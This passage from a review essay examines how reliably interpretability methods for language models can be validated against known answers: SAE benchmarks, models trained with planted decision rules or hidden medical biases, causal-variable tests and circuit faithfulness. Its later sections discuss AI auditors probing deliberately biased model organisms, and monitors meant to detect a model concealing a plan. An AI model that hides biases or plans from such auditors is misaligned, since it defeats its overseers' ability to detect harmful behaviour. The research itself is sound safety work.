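The true directions with their true strengths would explain 100% of the variance in these synthetic activations, so 71% leaves a lot unexplained. For a language model, nobody knows the highest achievable percentage, so it is much harder to recognise such a result as a failure.

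In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more structured test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Every feature above the lowest level has four children, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two siblings can never be active together. To make other features tend to occur together, they draw correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and activate a feature when its number exceeds a threshold set by how common the feature should be. An average activation contains 34 active features.

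The SAEs had only 4,096 features, fewer than the synthetic model, because a language model probably also has more features than any SAE trained on it. Each SAE feature's F1 score measures how well it detects the true feature with the closest direction. The best type, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations several times, using larger and larger subsets of its features, which pushes general concepts into the smallest subset. Logistic-regression probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information the SAEs missed was easy to read from the activations. The comparison is slightly uneven because two SAE features can match the same true feature, while each probe has its own.

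Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but were poor at recovering the true features, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction would have been a mistake here. These SAEs pick features one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more, which raised the explained variance of the Matching Pursuit SAEs but worsened their recovery of the true features. The SAEs seem to have used the accidental overlaps to improve the fit.

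SAEs did much better on this benchmark than in the smaller test, probably because its features are easier to separate. Each feature's direction has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the most similar other direction, compared with roughly 0.35 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The rarest features also occur far more often, about once in 2,000 activations instead of once in 300,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows which of these settings is closer to a language model, so the scores themselves can't be taken as estimates of how well SAEs work on one.

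They argue that the failures are still informative, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is mostly convincing, but a trained network might arrange its features so that they are easier for an SAE to recover than random directions are.

### Editing with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. They could not check the directions directly there, so they tested how much the usual scores depend on learning good directions. In one version of the SAE, all 73,728 directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

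In one test of editing, the researchers replace some of the SAE features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and convert the result back into activations. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves French as the language people speak there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72–0.74 when they had at least 160 active features. The version with nearly random directions did equally well or better, scoring up to 0.78. The version with completely fixed directions scored 0.57–0.62. Korznikov and colleagues describe their baselines as matching trained SAEs, which is fair for the nearly random version but not for the fixed one.

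The second version also has more freedom than "nearly random" may imply. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. It can therefore learn quite a lot, although 0.6 is below the 0.8 needed to count as recovery in the artificial data. The editing test also trains a mask to choose which features to replace. With more than 70,000 features available, training may find a combination that works even if few of the individual features represent anything in the model. A high score is therefore weak evidence that any single feature is the right one to edit.

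### A perfect SAE that scores badly

A known answer can help identify unreliable scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested several scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Using the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, Chanin built a perfect SAE with the first 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths. A sensible test should rank this SAE above any trained one.

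One test, spurious correlation removal, failed this check. It trains a probe for one feature, T, on examples where T always occurs together with another feature, S, so the probe learns to rely partly on S. It then switches off the SAE features most strongly associated with S and measures how much of this reliance disappears. At the standard setting, which switches off ten features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that the perfect SAE has only one feature for S, so the test also switches off nine features that represent other things.

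Chanin then checked whether better SAEs got higher scores, measuring quality by how closely their directions matched the true ones.

| Test | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features off | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features off | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features off | −0.03 |
| Sparse probing | +0.48 to +0.87 |

Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the probe for that category more than the probes for other categories. Sparse probing reads a few features without changing them, so the two unreliable tests were the ones that switch features off. On Gemma-2-2B, when these tests switched off 500 features, their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

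The Paris–Tokyo test needs a real language model, so Chanin could not compare its scores with an SAE's true quality. But its overall score was stable, varying by only 0.2% of its average when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared with 23% for targeted probe perturbation with 50 features turned off.

### Rules trained into a language model

An SAE feature is useful if it helps someone understand what a model will do. Researchers can test this directly by choosing a rule, training a language model to follow it, and checking whether a tool helps an investigator recover the rule.

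Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct to follow a known rule. Each copy answers "yes" or "no" to a case with ten fields, such as whether to buy a car with a certain price, colour and mileage. The rule is a random decision tree that tests one to four of the fields. They kept only models that followed it on more than 95% of validation cases. They trained a third of the models to give the true reasons for their answers, a third to give reasons based on irrelevant fields, and a third to give no reasons.

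The investigator is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 sees ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 other cases. The tools include:

- Gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in the representation of each field would affect the choice between "yes" and "no". RelP is a related method that passes relevance scores back from the answer to the input.
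- The logit lens, which turns the activations at each layer directly into next-token scores.
- SAE features, ranked by their estimated effect on the answer and accompanied by short descriptions.
- Circuit tracing, which maps the influence of features on one another and on the answer.

Another investigator gets no internal information but sees how the model continues after "yes, because" or "no, because". The table gives the percentage of the 90 answers that each investigator predicted correctly. The last column measures how well each investigator identified the fields in the rule.

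| Information besides the ten cases | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Field F1, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

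Asking the model for its reasons worked best when it gave its true ones. When models gave no reasons or false ones, RelP worked best, raising accuracy by 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively, compared with 2.9 and 2.6 points for ordinary gradients. The other tools made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

RelP helped investigators find the right fields much more than it helped them predict answers, because predicting answers also requires working out thresholds such as the maximum price. With rules that tested four fields, it raised the field score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. RelP also helped more when there were fewer examples. When investigators had three cases instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about 10 points if the reasons were false or absent.

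Zhong and colleagues looked at the raw scores to find out why the tools differed. For five of the fields in the car models, whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the field's identity and value explained. For the logit lens the figure was 2%, while the field's identity alone accounted for 47%, so the scores mostly reflected which words were in the question. The SAE scores separated fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance, although the SAE ranking also used gradients. The SAE seems to have lost the part of the gradient that distinguishes the two groups.

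A tool's gain does not necessarily come from new information. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the accuracy of the best possible predictor by at most

√(I/2),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer, given the new case, the ten examples and any stated reasons. If I is zero, the tool cannot help such a predictor. But GPT-5.1 is not the best possible predictor. A program that simply searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. With false reasons, this was only 0.2 points below RelP, without any access to the activations. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. Still, the ten cases evidently contained more than GPT-5.1 got out of them, so part of RelP's gain could come from directing its attention to the right fields.

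Using the tools better helped only a little. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations of the investigator and improved accuracy over RelP by one or two points. More than 45 discarded attempts, including some that used SAE features and attention weights, produced no new source of useful information.

### Retraining the models

The test assumes that a model with a planted rule otherwise resembles an ordinary language model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) checked this for 80 of the car models that give no reasons, comparing each with the original Gemma model on general knowledge, conversation, reasoning on maths problems, and activations on ordinary text. A "model organism" is a model trained to have a chosen behaviour so that researchers can study it.

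Planting the rules had lowered the models' conversation scores to an average of 85.7% of the original model's. It had also changed their maths reasoning enough that a judge could tell it from the original's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. Zhong and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The judge's accuracy fell to between 53% and 58%, depending on the depth of the rule, and conversation scores rose to about 94% of the original's.

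The Pando experiment was then repeated with nine investigators on both sets of models. The logit lens became more useful on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in the four quality measures explained 25% of the variation in how much the lens's accuracy changed, beyond the effect of the rule's depth. RelP showed the opposite tendency for conversation, but this could easily be chance, given the number of tools tested.

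These results show that a tool's usefulness can depend on how researchers planted the rule, even when the rule stays the same. They do not settle whether the tools keep the same ranking after retraining, because the logit lens could gain most on the models that recovered best and still be less accurate than RelP on average.

Individual results are also noisy. When Wang and colleagues ran the RelP investigator five times on one model with a three-field rule, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. They therefore repeated every test five times and dropped the highest and lowest results. Zhong and colleagues' averages over 240 models per condition should be much more stable.

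A more serious problem is that some trees of depth d depend on fewer than d fields, although Zhong and colleagues describe them as depending on exactly d. Suppose a tree tests the colour and then the drivetrain, and gives "yes" for two of the four outcomes. If both are for black cars, the drivetrain makes no difference. Wang and colleagues found that a single field determined every answer for 10 of 20 trees of depth two and 2 of 20 of depth three.

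In the released models, simple rules were easier to guess, and training a model on them did less damage to its general knowledge. As a result, every investigator based on GPT-5.1 did better when the model had more general knowledge. So did the investigator that saw only the ten cases, which the model's general knowledge could not have affected. These correlations nearly led to a false conclusion, but they disappeared once Wang and colleagues allowed for how simple each rule was. Comparing results before and after retraining avoids the problem because each rule stays the same.

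Tools are harder to rank when the planted behaviour is more realistic. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then tried to identify the bias through conversation, either with one tool or without any. SAE features, a refined version of the logit lens, and steering towards honesty all helped the auditor identify the racial bias, but steering made it slightly worse at identifying the age bias.

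In one of the age-bias cases, the patient was taking valproic acid, but the steered model wrote about lithium. The steering caused this error, which the auditor took as evidence about the model. The auditor spent one attempt pursuing a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested the patient's age. The auditor's average score fell from 3.11 to 1, the minimum on a five-point scale.

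Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning and advise against mixing in general chat data without a specific reason. In all six of their comparisons, such data made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the original's, for instance because it contained more bullet points. They also suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones,

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained.

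In one model with the age bias, the bias was about as strong as before at q = 0.8 and dropped below the required level only when q was 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy recovered as q fell.

That required level is much looser than in Pando. A model counted as having the age bias if it chose aggressive treatment for at least 60% of the young test patients and at most 30% of the others. The original Llama model already chose it for about 30% of the young patients. The auditor's correct answer therefore only roughly describes what these models do, whereas a decision tree predicts nearly every answer of a Pando model.

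## What carries over to models of natural language

Ordinary language models have no rulebook or simulator to check edits against, so researchers usually test whether the effects of patches match a hypothesis about the model's variables. Three benchmarks standardise such tests. MIB covers tasks from arithmetic to school science questions. It also includes part of RAVEL, which tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others. CausalGym compares similar methods on linguistic tasks.

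### No agreed list of variables

The *MIB* team suppose that a language model answers a multiple-choice question in two steps, first finding the position of the correct option and then looking up its label. An example from Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, shows how a patch can test this. One question states that coconuts are brown, asks for their colour, and lists four options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown comes second, so the answer is C. Another question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. A researcher patches activations from the second question into the first:

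- If the patched directions store the position, the model should choose the fourth option of the coconut question and answer A.
- If they store the label, it should answer D.

The text never states the position, so the model has to track it, much as an Othello model tracks the board.

The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the expected answer in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Carry" is the 1 carried from the units to the tens when adding two numbers.

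| What the researchers patched | Option's position | Option's label | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 31 (35) |
| Selected single neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected SAE features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 32 (44) |
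| All the activations | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 29 (35) |

The position results are good evidence that the model tracks something like position. The carry results, which the team describes as no better than chance, are much harder to interpret. When an edit to an Othello board fails, researchers at least know that the board exists and affects which moves are legal. Gemma-2, by contrast, may have no carry variable, or it may store one in a nonlinear form that these methods cannot find. DAS did somewhat better in Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 54% and reaching 65% at the best layer, perhaps because that model's tokenizer encodes a multi-digit number as a single token.

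*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved the search for causal variables in a later competition on the same benchmark. This is consistent with some variables having a nonlinear form. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm, so a better score is only weak evidence that the variables are nonlinear.

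Joshi and colleagues argue that, without true labels for a model's concepts, researchers can identify only what their interventions can distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. On this view, the correct list of variables for text may always depend on the tools used to study it.

Muratore and Mathis avoid part of the problem by taking the expected answers from the model itself. A researcher lists the possible answers and states how a patch should change them. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three labels 0.05. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.85, gives the model's "reading" of the position, (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). After a patch from a question whose fourth option is correct, the reading for the coconut question should match that question's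 reading, with most of the probability on the coconut question's own fourth label. Training then searches for the subspace in which patches have this effect.

With the same amount of data and training, Muratore and Mathis did about as well as supervised methods on the *MIB* tasks. On science questions, their subspace followed the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. This is useful for finding out what a model does, but it does not provide an independent reference response, because the expected answers come from the model under test.

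### Edits that change several meanings at once

Half of the RAVEL questions in *MIB* are about the attribute that the researchers tried to change, and half are about another attribute, which should stay the same. A patch that changes everything about a city, or nothing, should therefore score about 50%. Patching all the activations scored between 45% and 49% on average. DAS did better on all three attributes, but even at its best layer it got about a third of the country questions wrong.

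The right answer is also less clear than in Othello. Under the hypothesis behind these tests, country, continent and language are independent, so if an edit places Paris in Japan, the model should still say that Paris is in Europe. A model that answers "Asia" fails the test, although that may be a sensible inference from the new country. The rules of Othello determine what follows from flipping a disc, but researchers have to decide which facts about a city should change together.

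### Many variables in the same place

Even a few components of a language model can carry several kinds of information. Earlier research on GPT-2 small found four attention heads that help it predict the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. These heads carry information about the identity and position of the repeated name.

*MIB* tried to edit position and identity separately and measured the squared error between the model's scores and those the paper's hypothesis predicted. Assigning whole heads to each variable gave an error of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Using directions that DAS found inside the heads reduced the error to 2.20 and 2.08. The directions separated the variables better than whole heads did, but the error was still large.

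Overlap between feature directions adds to the difficulty. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, adding one unit of a feature also moves the activations an average of about 0.15 units along the direction of its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A small side effect may be harmless in a network with one task, but in a language model the neighbouring direction could matter for an unrelated task that the researchers never test.

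### How the rest of the model responds

A language model often has more than one way to reach an answer. In GPT-2 small, when researchers switch off attention heads that normally supply the right name, other heads partly take over, so a component can be important even if removing it changes little. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that the model needs it or that no other component could do the same. They recommend testing both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting it removes the behaviour.

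Interventions can also change how the untouched parts work. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from outside it and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's, a score called faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score identifies which of two equal-sized circuits gives the full model's answer more often on new prompts.

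The worse circuit sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues suspected that this happened because replacing signals from outside a circuit gives the remaining components inputs they would not get in a normal run. They selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original outside signals. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both the prompts used in the search and new ones. For 60 pairs, a small restoration was enough, typically affecting 17 connections into one component.

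They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result shows that the surrounding signals can determine the ranking, but not that these signals explain every error. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on replacing signals with ones from other prompts, so it may have a milder form of the same problem.

### Situations that the text never contains

Random Othello games include many strange positions, but people write mostly about situations that make sense to them, so some variables may never change independently in the training text. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every change of topic in the data also changes the sentiment, no method can separate the two from that data, and any direction it finds will mix them. Steering with that direction may work well on texts where sentiment and topic match but fail on a cheerful text about a gloomy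 subject.

This may be one reason why edits that work in an experiment can fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when researchers rephrased the prompt, and others in which probes failed on new kinds of text. The poor results of the Othello model trained on championship games show that synthetic testbeds can have the same problem, but researchers can solve it there by generating more varied games. For language models, *MIB* takes the smaller step of writing its private test of the name task with names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

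### Do methods rank the same way?

These gaps would matter less to someone choosing a method if the same methods did best on synthetic testbeds and on language models. Nobody seems to have measured systematically whether they do, but two studies allow rough comparisons.

The *MIB* team tested circuit-discovery methods on four language models and on one small network that they had trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. For the language models, they defined the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

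f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the scores of two possible answers and ∅ is the network with every component patched. If f is 1, the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. They then measured the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is the best possible result. For the known circuit they could use the AUROC, where 1 is best.

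| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, names (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

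Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The full results cover eleven combinations of language model and task, with seven to ten methods or variants ranked in each. The correlation between these rankings and the ranking on the known circuit is between 0.54 and 0.70 for ten of the combinations, and −0.03 for the eleventh, which uses GPT-2 small.

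This moderate agreement is better than it may look, because rankings also differ between language models. On the name task, the rankings for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B correlate at only 0.47. But the comparison uses only one known network, and random choice scored 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests a fair amount of noise.

Geng and colleagues ran four methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models. The first two columns of numbers in the table show how often the resulting circuits gave the full model's answer (or, for one task about years, an acceptable answer), averaged over tasks. The last two show how often the worse of two circuits from the same method had the better faithfulness score when the replacement signals came from other prompts.

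| Method | Correct answers, InterpBench | Correct answers, language models | Wrong preference, InterpBench | Wrong preference, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 86.7% | 74.6% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 78.8% | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 78.7% | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 98.2% | 63.9% | 16.2% | 13.2% |

EAP-IG found the best circuits on both InterpBench and the language models, though its lead on the language models was small. Edge-based probing was second on InterpBench and last on the language models, mostly because its circuits gave the model's answer only 33% of the time on one task, completing acronyms.

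Faithfulness also put fewer pairs in the wrong order on InterpBench overall (8.7%) than on the language models (18.0%). EAP-IG had the fewest pairs in the wrong order on InterpBench but the most on language models. This is probably partly because nearly all its InterpBench circuits were perfect, which left few pairs where one circuit was better than the other. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups also differ in tasks, models and candidate circuits.

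In both groups, faithfulness was most reliable when the replacement signals came from other prompts, less reliable with average signals, and least reliable with zeros. Someone who decided between these options using InterpBench alone would have chosen correctly for language models but expected too few errors.

For SAEs the evidence is more encouraging, though less precise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their benchmark shows the same strengths and weaknesses of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs that researchers had already seen in language models, and the same near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to language models. However, the benchmark did not predict these patterns, since they were already known. Some of the language-model evidence also comes from SAEBench, and Chanin later showed that two of its tests are unreliable.

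Supervised methods have outperformed SAEs in both synthetic settings and language models. Probes trained with labels found known features better than SAEs did in board games and artificial activations, and DAS beat SAE features on nearly every variable in *MIB*. In language models, SAE features did no better than single neurons.

### If a method fails on a known case

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for SAEs, and Gupta and colleagues, for circuits, argue that a method that fails on an easy known case is unlikely to work on a real model. Suppose that 90% of the methods that work on language models pass an easy test, as do 60% of those that don't. A researcher who starts out 50% confident in a method should drop to 20% if it fails but rise only to 60% if it passes. Failing an easy test is thus more informative than passing it. But if some peculiarity of the test network made 40% of the good methods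 fail, the same share as of the bad ones, a failure should not change the researcher's confidence.

Such peculiarities do occur in practice. EAP did badly in Gupta and colleagues' original comparison, possibly because their networks had unusually small gradients, but in *MIB* it came close to the best method on nearly every language-model task. Exact patching of each edge did worse than random choice on the known circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2 small. The known-circuit result may also have been a fluke, since *MIB* ran this slow method on fewer examples.

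An edit can also fail because of the test rather than the method. In the version of Othello without flipping, editing a disc's colour does nothing because the model does not need to store colours separately. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a method that fails in a known case will also fail on models of natural language if the known case is easier in every way that matters to the method, which researchers have to check. An SAE's failure to recover directions from a sum of directions probably meets this condition, but a gradient method's failure on a network with almost no gradients does not.

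### If a method succeeds on a known case

The second inference, that a method which succeeds on a known case can be trusted elsewhere, has clearer counterexamples. Information flow routes is a method that compares what one component writes with what another reads, without making interventions. It did as well on the known circuit as EAP-IG, the best method overall on language models, but did worse than random choice in three of the eleven language-model tests.

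Compiled networks make this kind of mistake especially easy. A method that patches single neurons could find every variable in a Tracr model, but in Gemma-2 single neurons did worse on average than DAS directions for five of the six variables. A researcher who had tuned a method on compiled weights might never have learned that it needed to look for directions that combine several neurons. Networks trained with SIIT have more realistic weights, but edge-based probing did well on them and still failed on acronyms in a language model.

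Success may not even carry over to a slightly different question about the same network. In one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues made many altered versions of the known circuit, and none had a better faithfulness score than the original. When they compared the altered versions with each other, the worse one had the better score in 4.5% to 18.2% of cases, depending on the replacement signals. The second comparison is more relevant to language models, where researchers usually have to choose between imperfect circuits.

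Success on a known case is better evidence that a method will work on a language model if researchers know why it worked and can check that the same condition holds in the language model. For example, Liu and Chen searched for hidden pathways in unmodified models, and their results give some support to patching on the tasks they tested. Zhong and colleagues' Pando models are closer to natural language models than a model trained on a board game is, but their planted rules are much simpler than most of what a language model does.

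### The dispute over toy models

Neel Nanda, who helped find the linear board directions in Othello-GPT, has described his work on the model as a bet. Small models are easy to study because the correct behaviour is known, but they can easily become irrelevant to language models. He thought this had happened with his earlier work on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data.

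Nanda did not expect the circuits in Othello-GPT to reappear in a large language model. He hoped that both would follow the same general principles and that studying Othello-GPT would give researchers useful practice. He pointed out that legal Othello has a single, complete world model that is extremely useful for the task, so a network can devote much of its capacity to it. A language model might build one only where the benefit justifies the capacity it uses. To play legal chess, for instance, it could often look up where a piece last moved.

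Some later results support the idea that findings from synthetic environments carry over to language models. Researchers found late layers that they could read but not edit in both Othello models and a language model. Emneby and colleagues' explanation of why accurate probes can make poor edits also held in Llama-2. Both of these findings concern how edits fail rather than a particular circuit.

By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Josh Engels and other members of the team, describes this change. In a talk at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended testing ideas on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for the real goal. One example that had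 influenced him was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

Joshi and colleagues object that a proxy task is itself a known case from which researchers want to generalise. Success on the proxy supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on SAE features, which worked on familiar data and failed on new data. They propose stating in advance what quantity an experiment measures and which assumptions must hold for the result to transfer. This would help researchers predict failures, but many of those assumptions concern the structure of a language model and are hard to test.

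Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading their output. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate incidents in which a model has already done something harmful, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

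These aims make the lack of a reference answer a more pressing problem. If a monitor reports that a model is concealing a plan, the people relying on it need to know how often such reports are right, but after a real incident nobody can look up what the model was representing. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Researchers could measure the tools' error rate on models deliberately trained to conceal something, but the result would depend on how closely the trained behaviour resembles concealment that arises by itself.
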